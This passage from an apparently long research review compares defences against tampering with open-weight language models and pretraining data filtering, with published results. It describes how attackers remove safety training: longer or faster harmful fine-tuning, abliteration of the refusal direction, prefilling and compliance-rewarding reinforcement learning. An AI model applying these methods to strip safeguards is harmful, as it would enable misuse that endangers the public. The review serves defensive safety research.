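Hossain and colleagues tested a partly different set of defences under stronger attacks. Besides CRL and TAR, they tested Booster, SDD, T-Vaccine, CTRL and RSN-Tune. They applied each of the seven defences themselves, mostly with the settings from the original papers, to Llama-3-8B base, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then ran the full set of TamperBench attacks on all 21 resulting models.

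Booster, SDD and RSN-Tune made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the defended models' average harmfulness after the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. RSN-Tune retrains the neurons most involved in refusals and is meant to prevent accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, so its failure against deliberate attacks is less surprising. But Hossain and colleagues found no benefit against harmless fine-tuning either, even when they ran the developers' own code.

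T-Vaccine and CTRL are the two defences mentioned earlier that cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to slightly below the level of random guessing and still left them harmful after the attacks. T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers, and CTRL rewrites training data into more predictable text.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CTRL kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. With T-Vaccine, the model copied the examples or stopped before giving an answer, and it refused too often when the prompt contained no examples.

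The damage from CTRL seems to come from the training data or settings, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of data, without CTRL's rewriting, had a similar effect. T-Vaccine's developers measured ability only after customers fine-tuned the model for a task, so they may not have designed it to be useful before that.

A possible objection is that the TamperBench versions were faulty copies. The team's own checks suggest otherwise for most of them.

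- Booster cut Llama 2 7B's harmfulness after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03.
- T-Vaccine held the attack success rate on the same model to 7%, even better than the 15% in the original paper.
- SDD withstood an attack with 10 harmful examples. With 50 or 100, the model's general ability fell, as SDD's developers intended. This version used a learning rate 40 times higher than the original's, which had produced little effect.

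These defences worked under roughly the conditions their developers designed them for, but failed when attackers used 1,350 harmful examples and searched for the best settings.

### What a weak attack can show

To see whether better settings would help, Hossain and colleagues designed a weakened LoRA attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. They found the strongest version of this attack on each undefended model, then tuned the defences Booster and TAR-V against it. TAR-V is a simplified TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on each defended model. This search matters because a defence tuned against one fixed attack could fail against another equally weak one.

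| Tuned defence and model | Weak attack: harmfulness before tuning | Weak attack: after tuning | Strong attack: after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B base | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

Tuning the defences' settings also reduced their damage to model capabilities in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro accuracy by 14 points with its default settings and by 8 after tuning.

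The drop from 0.56 to 0.07 is large and could be useful to a fine-tuning service, which controls how long training lasts. If the service also screens the data, an attacker has to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, as in the weakened attack. The developer can use Booster alongside the screening and the final test to reduce the harm from a dataset that passes the screening.

An attacker who downloads Qwen3-8B with the same defence can ignore these limits and train on harmful data alone for as long as necessary, which produces a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. The defence can therefore be worth adopting for a service even though it is nearly useless for an open-weight release.

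The result is probably optimistic even for a service, because the weakened attack used plain harmful examples. Jailbreak-tuning is usually the stronger attack, and Hossain and colleagues did not test the tuned defences against a weakened form of it. A service would need to run that test before relying on Booster.

### BECON and the number of training passes

BECON, a defence that Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, combines an idea close to Booster's with a change to the shape of the harmful loss. It trains the model to minimise

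L = L_align + λ₁L_plateau + λ₂ min|g_k|² − λ₃ max|g_k|²

The plateau term flattens the loss on harmful data around the released weights. Like Booster, it simulates one training step on harmful data and penalises the resulting drop in that loss, but it gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most.

The last two terms make the loss steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number, and a high one can slow training. Take the loss ½(100x² + y²), whose condition number is 100. A learning rate of 0.02 or more makes training unstable in the steep x direction. At 0.01, x reaches its best value in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. If the 100 becomes 1,000, the learning rate has to be about ten times smaller, and y takes 693 steps to halve.

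Measuring these curvatures exactly is impractical in a model with billions of parameters. BECON instead splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient g_k for each. Training then makes the smallest of these gradients smaller and the largest larger, as a rough substitute for changing the curvatures.

BECON did well in tests that imitate a fine-tuning service. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics problems and 20% harmful. The attack success rate was 23.9% after ordinary safety training, 9.1% with Booster and 3.7% with BECON. BECON had the lowest rate in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It also remained effective when the harmful examples came from a dataset other than the one used to train the defence.

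On the mathematics task, the plateau term alone gave 10.4% and the curvature terms alone gave 20.1%, so each seems to need the other there. When a news-classification task replaced the mathematics, however, the curvature terms alone did as well as full BECON on the same model.

The test for open weights used only harmful data and let the attacker train for longer. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B.

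| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1% | 3% | 27% | 50% | 53% |
| Booster | 1% | 3% | 24% | 49% | 52% |
| Vaccine | 2% | 8% | 30% | 55% | 59% |
| RepNoise | 13% | 16% | 16% | 43% | 56% |
| TAR | 43% | 51% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

BECON looks almost perfect after five training passes but has lost most of its effect after fifty. An evaluation that stopped at five or ten would have been misleading, as Zloczower and colleagues warned. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

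It is hard to tell how much protection is left after 100 passes because the comparison has no undefended model. The attack can reach at least 59%, as it did against Vaccine, so BECON may still provide a few points of protection. Booster did slightly better than BECON at most of these lengths, so there is little reason to think the curvature terms help against longer training.

An attacker can also raise the learning rate instead of training for 50 passes. After five passes, a fivefold increase raised BECON's attack success rate from 1% to 34%, and a tenfold increase raised it to 48%. The bowl-shaped example helps explain this. A plateau and a high condition number both reduce how far the model moves in each step, so the attacker can compensate by taking more steps or by taking larger ones, as long as they aren't large enough to make training unstable.

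RepNoise's apparent lead over BECON after 20 passes comes from a lucky run. With three random seeds, RepNoise's rate after 20 passes was 16%, 44% and 37%, and BECON's was 27%, 25% and 25%. BECON is at least more predictable, so its developer would be less likely to overestimate it from one good result.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that full fine-tuning raised the attack success rate to no more than 5.9%. That attack used just 100 harmful examples and at most five passes, so it tests BECON only under conditions where the defence is already strong.

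The same applies to their test on hazardous biology. They added BECON to a method that removes knowledge from Zephyr, then retrained the model on 60 samples of the removed material. The retrained model answered 36% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 63% without BECON. BECON therefore helped against a very small attack, but the test leaves the effect of thousands of samples unknown.

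With BECON, Llama 2's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, while its scores on a science test and a common-sense test fell by about four points each. This modest loss of ability makes BECON a reasonable candidate for a service that controls the length and speed of training.

### Abliteration of SEAM and TAR

Attackers can also get round these defences without longer training. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, then removed the refusals by abliteration. SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient. Abliteration edits the weights without computing a gradient, so it should not set off the trap.

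The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, with and without prefilling the start of the answer.

| Model | No defence, abliteration | SEAM, abliteration | SEAM, with prefilling too | TAR, abliteration | TAR, with prefilling too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 68% | 38% | 61% | 16% | 11% |
| Llama 3B | 59% | 41% | 80% | 22% | 13% |
| Llama 8B | 85% | 73% | 73% | 26% | 28% |
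| Qwen, 1–2B | 70% | 16% | 63% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemma 1B | 93% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 66% |

At 8B, TAR held abliteration's success rate to 26%, compared with 73% for SEAM. TAR also did much better than SEAM on the smaller Llama models. Neither defence helped much on Gemma. On Qwen, SEAM held the success rate to 16%, but adding prefilling to the attack raised it to 63%.

Counting the best of up to 96 edits matters little for SEAM. A single edit, chosen in advance using other requests, still succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against the 8B SEAM model, but on only 6% against TAR. With ten edits, the rates were 70% and 15%.

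TAR's lead depends on the judge, so it is less secure than it looks here. In a later experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the team used a different judge and held-out BeaverTails questions. Abliteration succeeded on 98% of requests with SEAM and 83% with TAR, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 15. A judge that counts only genuinely harmful answers may score TAR's weak or garbled replies as failed attacks, while a more lenient judge scores them as successes.

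Kuo and colleagues also report contradictory results for HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. They give TAR's rate under the full search as 33% in one place and 77% in another. The higher figure is more believable, because they report 59% for only ten randomly chosen edits, and a search over all 96 can't do worse than a search over ten of them.

They suggest that TAR resists abliteration better because its training suppresses harmful behaviour more strongly, and they find that its activations separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly. Loss of ability is another possible explanation.

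| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy | Similarity to reference answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.0% | 31.6 | 0.1% |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 31.3 | 2.6% |
| TAR | 47.4% | 28.9 | 2.4% |

The middle column shows how similar the model's answers to ordinary instructions are to reference answers, and higher is better. SEAM lowers MMLU by five points and barely lowers this score, while TAR lowers MMLU by about 21 points. The damage is worse in small models. At 1B parameters, TAR lowered the similarity score from 29.0 to 22.9, and the model refused 5.4% of harmless requests. TAR's partial success may therefore come as much from weaker answers as from stronger refusals.

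### Training against abliteration

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which follows the simulated-attack template with abliteration as the attack. During training, ART removes the refusal direction from one layer at a time and finds the layer where the removal makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the weights so that the edited model is less likely to give those answers. A second loss term trains the unedited model to keep giving safe answers.

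On Gemma 1B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. ART alone made Gemma refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none, but adding it to TAR reduced such refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

The experiment with the second judge also included a fine-tuning attack, with 20 passes over data that was 10% harmful.

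| Llama 3.1 8B with | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 99% |
| Vaccine | 57% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 74% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

RepNoise, Booster and SEAM barely helped against the fine-tuning attack, at 76%, 72% and 73%. SEAM's developers would object that a self-destruction defence should be judged by its effect on the model's ability. Kuo and colleagues don't report ability after fine-tuning, so SEAM's 73% could come from a harmful model that is still useful or from a broken one.

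ART by itself gives no protection against fine-tuning, so a developer would have to combine it with another defence. TAR with ART has the lowest attack success rate in the table under fine-tuning and nearly the lowest under abliteration. But an attacker needs only one method to work, and abliteration still succeeds on two-thirds of requests.

ART has also been tested only against the kind of attack it was trained on, which edits one layer at a time. TAR's history is a reason to expect worse results if an attacker edits several layers together or finds the refusal direction in another way. Kuo and colleagues describe ART as a first step and argue that defences will remain vulnerable to simple attacks as long as the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

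## Models trained without the dangerous material

The defences covered so far start with a model that has already learned harmful material and try to stop attackers from extracting it. A developer can instead keep that material out of the pretraining data, so that attackers can get little of it from the model even after fine-tuning removes the model's refusals.

A refusal test can't detect this kind of protection. Suppose an attack makes two models comply with every request, so both have an attack success rate of 100%. On an exam of hazardous knowledge where guessing gives 25%, one model scores 70% and the other 30%. After a correction for guessing, the first knows about 60% of the answers and the second about 7%. To make the second model dangerous, the attacker has to find text that contains the missing knowledge and train the model on it, which takes more work than removing refusals.

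### The Deep Ignorance filter

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without text about hazardous biology.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier determines which flagged documents to remove. Building and running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

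The "strong" filter uses only the list and removes everything it flags, which is 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter uses the classifier only in the final phase, where it removes 5.0% of documents. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, so the strong filter probably discards a lot of useful science.

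The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each possible answer separately, so it can't compare them.

| Model, before any attack | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
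|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

In the second format, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. In the multiple-choice format, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, which could reflect leftover knowledge or test-taking skill. Filtering had no consistent effect on general ability. But these models are weak by commercial standards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions, so a filter for a model of that quality would have more knowledge to keep out.

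### Ten thousand steps of relearning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is 20 times as many steps as TAR's developers now say it resists. Some of the papers were sources for the WMDP exam questions, so the attacker had close to ideal data.

The filtered models resisted this attack better than any other model in the study, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over post-training defences. Even so, the filtered models' scores can improve during the attack, according to a separate summary by O'Brien, who led the project. The paper plots this recovery but doesn't list final scores, so it shows which defence lasted longest more clearly than how much knowledge the models regained.

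The post-training defences in the comparison were circuit breakers, alone and combined with latent adversarial training. Before fine-tuning, they suppressed hazardous knowledge about as well as filtering did, and slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid them, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. This is good evidence that circuit breakers only suppress knowledge that the filtered models lack. Two other defences, RepNoise and TAR, had failed similar checks.

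Filtering did worse in one tampering test, where an attack that disturbs the model's activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but not in the other format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice exams.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly 0.2% of the GPU time needed to pretrain the model, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the difficulty, since some of the money paid for exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

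*Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing what a model learned back to its training data, supports the view that data quality matters. Its developers retrained the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, most of them from the hazardous papers, and estimated how much each token contributed to the WMDP score. Leaving out the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. A small part of the text seems to account for much of what the model learns, so the finding that a model resists 300 million tokens applies to a particular dataset, and the number could be too high or too low for another.

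### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could therefore make up for some of what it never learned.

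Adding circuit breakers to filtered models helped them resist answering even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breakers disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. However, no model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

How much this limit matters depends on what the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because someone who can find the right passage can also read it. This is convincing for their test, in which each abstract contains the answer, but less so for an attacker who needs help understanding a technical paper or combining several. The test didn't measure that kind of help.

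The same limit could be useful for closed models. A developer could train a model without the hazardous material and give it access to a specialist database only when it works for trusted users.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights. They wanted to know how capable a skilled attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

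They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance. This reduced refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability, similar to the result for gpt-oss-20B in the Microsoft comparison. They then trained one version to do biology research with a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

One of their biology tests shows that a refusal test doesn't measure what a model knows. The biology test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused every question. After the attack, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

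The attack achieved little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused on these tests, so the attack had no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking challenges improved its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, and the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless given hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

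| Compared with the attacked gpt-oss-120b | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | One point worse on one of OpenAI's four tests, better on the other three; about equal on outside tests | Equal or better |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | Mostly equal or somewhat worse | Not compared |

A model reaches OpenAI's internal threshold for "High" biological capability if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the attacked model stayed below this threshold and the equivalent one for cybersecurity. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

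These results don't show whether gpt-oss is more resistant than other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the others. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. If anything, the omission strengthens their conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. But they also warn that small additions to risk can be dangerous if many developers make them one after another.

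The comparison is also out of date. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5. A developer releasing weights now would have to compare its model with much stronger ones, and finding it no better than what is already available would be less reassuring than it was in 2025.

### What filtering did for gpt-oss

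OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction. After removing the refusals from both models, they found that gpt-oss did no worse in biology than its general ability would predict, which suggests that the halving didn't work.

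This doesn't contradict the Deep Ignorance results, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every document on the subject, while OpenAI left about half of the text in those datasets. A model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that hide a modest effect. The comparison doesn't measure how well the separate filter for hazardous text worked.

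OpenAI also didn't try to teach gpt-oss the material it had filtered out. Reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses what it knows, and Wallace and colleagues say that further pretraining on the removed documents might have made the model more dangerous. Their "worst case" therefore doesn't include the main attack that O'Brien and colleagues studied.

### Harms that need no rare knowledge

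Filtering suits subjects where the danger comes from specific facts found in relatively few documents. But much harmful text requires no specialist knowledge. A model can write a threatening letter, a racist joke or a plausible fake message from a bank with the same command of language that makes it useful for everything else.

SafeLM is a 1.7B model whose developers tried to address harmful behaviour more broadly during pretraining. According to a summary by HyperAI, they filtered out some harmful text, rewrote some to give it an ethical context, and added tags to help the model recognise harmful content.

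O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model from this project on 3,900 harmful examples. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering can remove knowledge but not propensities, such as a willingness to comply or a toxic style. A model may even need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Their explanation fits the results, but the models differ in size and training as well as in what was filtered, so the experiment isn't a clean test of it.

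*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from an ICML 2026 workshop, tested SafeLM, Qwen3.5-9B and a 1B Llama model with a self-destruction defence like SEAM's against two attacks that need no training. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other removed the refusal signal from the model's activations. Harmful responses rose substantially, including in models whose safeguards were meant to withstand fine-tuning. The three models differ too much in size and origin for the study to rank their kinds of safety training, but it does show that safety pretraining like SafeLM's can leave a model open to these attacks.

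Changing what a model learns about harmful text may work better than removing the text. *Beyond Safe Data*, also from ICML 2026, describes adding short safety comments throughout the pretraining data, so that the model learns to judge what it has just read. In 1.7B models, this substantially reduced the success of fine-tuning attacks. According to the paper, filtering may fall short even for technical subjects because a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful.

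Cybersecurity may be one of those subjects. Finding a flaw in software takes largely the same skills whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, and gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's tests came mostly from weaknesses in general competence. A filter that removed these skills would probably make the model worse at programming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists which abilities data curation can suppress as an open question.

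### How hard relearning is in later studies

Later researchers have mostly used medicine or general biology as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61M to 1.8B parameters and compared two ways of removing medicine from the training data. Document filtering drops whole documents, as in Deep Ignorance, while token filtering hides only the medical words and phrases.

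At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical tokens removed from its data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods worked better as models got larger.

The advantage shrinks considerably once an attacker starts fine-tuning. The table compares how much training different models needed to relearn the missing subject. Shilov, Rathi and their colleagues compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the chosen subject.

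| Study | Model | Subject | Method | Training needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | Hazardous biology | Document filtering | Over 10 times as much as with post-training defences |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254M | Biology | Document filtering | 6.5 to 7 times as much as with RMU |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8B | Medicine | Document filtering | 1.5 times as much as with RMU |
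| Rathi and Radford | 1.8B | Medicine | Token removal | 13 times as much as with RMU |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1B | Medicine | Filtering plus suppression | Over 20 times as much as with filtering alone |

The figure of 1.5 for document filtering suggests that the tenfold advantage in Deep Ignorance is not a general rule. Medicine is a much broader subject than hazardous biology and appears in many kinds of documents, so a document filter probably misses more of it. The studies also measured relearning differently. Deep Ignorance used exam questions, while the others measured how well the model predicts text on the subject.

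Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested what happens when a filter misses some of its target. They tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and filtering lost much of its effect when even a small share of the Spanish text slipped through. Their alternative reserves a few parts of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject changes only those parts, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled text on the subject tends to change the same parts, so labelling errors do less damage. In the biology experiment, this method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. It resisted relearning as well as the stricter of two document filters did. Relearning took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for RMU.

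*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression. During pretraining on filtered text, it regularly inserts training steps that make medical text less probable. This also reduces general ability somewhat, but the trade-off improves as models get larger. Its gain of more than twentyfold on top of filtering is the most promising result in the table, though it comes from a 1B model.

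Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who wants to combine data filtering with refusal training therefore has a reason to prefer token filtering, at least for small models.

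Results are less encouraging for models of biological sequences, which learn from proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the removed viral proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. Restoring it took more computation in larger models, but they also use more computation per training step, so they don't necessarily need more data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, whose developers had excluded some dangerous sequences, and found that its activations could predict how virulent a virus is without any fine-tuning of the model. They did so about as well as the activations of a model trained on unfiltered data. Such a model can apparently use related sequences to infer some of what the filter removed.

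Researchers don't yet know how well filtering protects large language models. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models needed fewer tokens to relearn medicine relative to their pretraining, although unlearning weakened faster with size than filtering did. The largest language model in any of these relearning experiments has 6.9B parameters. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who finds a gap in the filter can't fully fix it without retraining the model.
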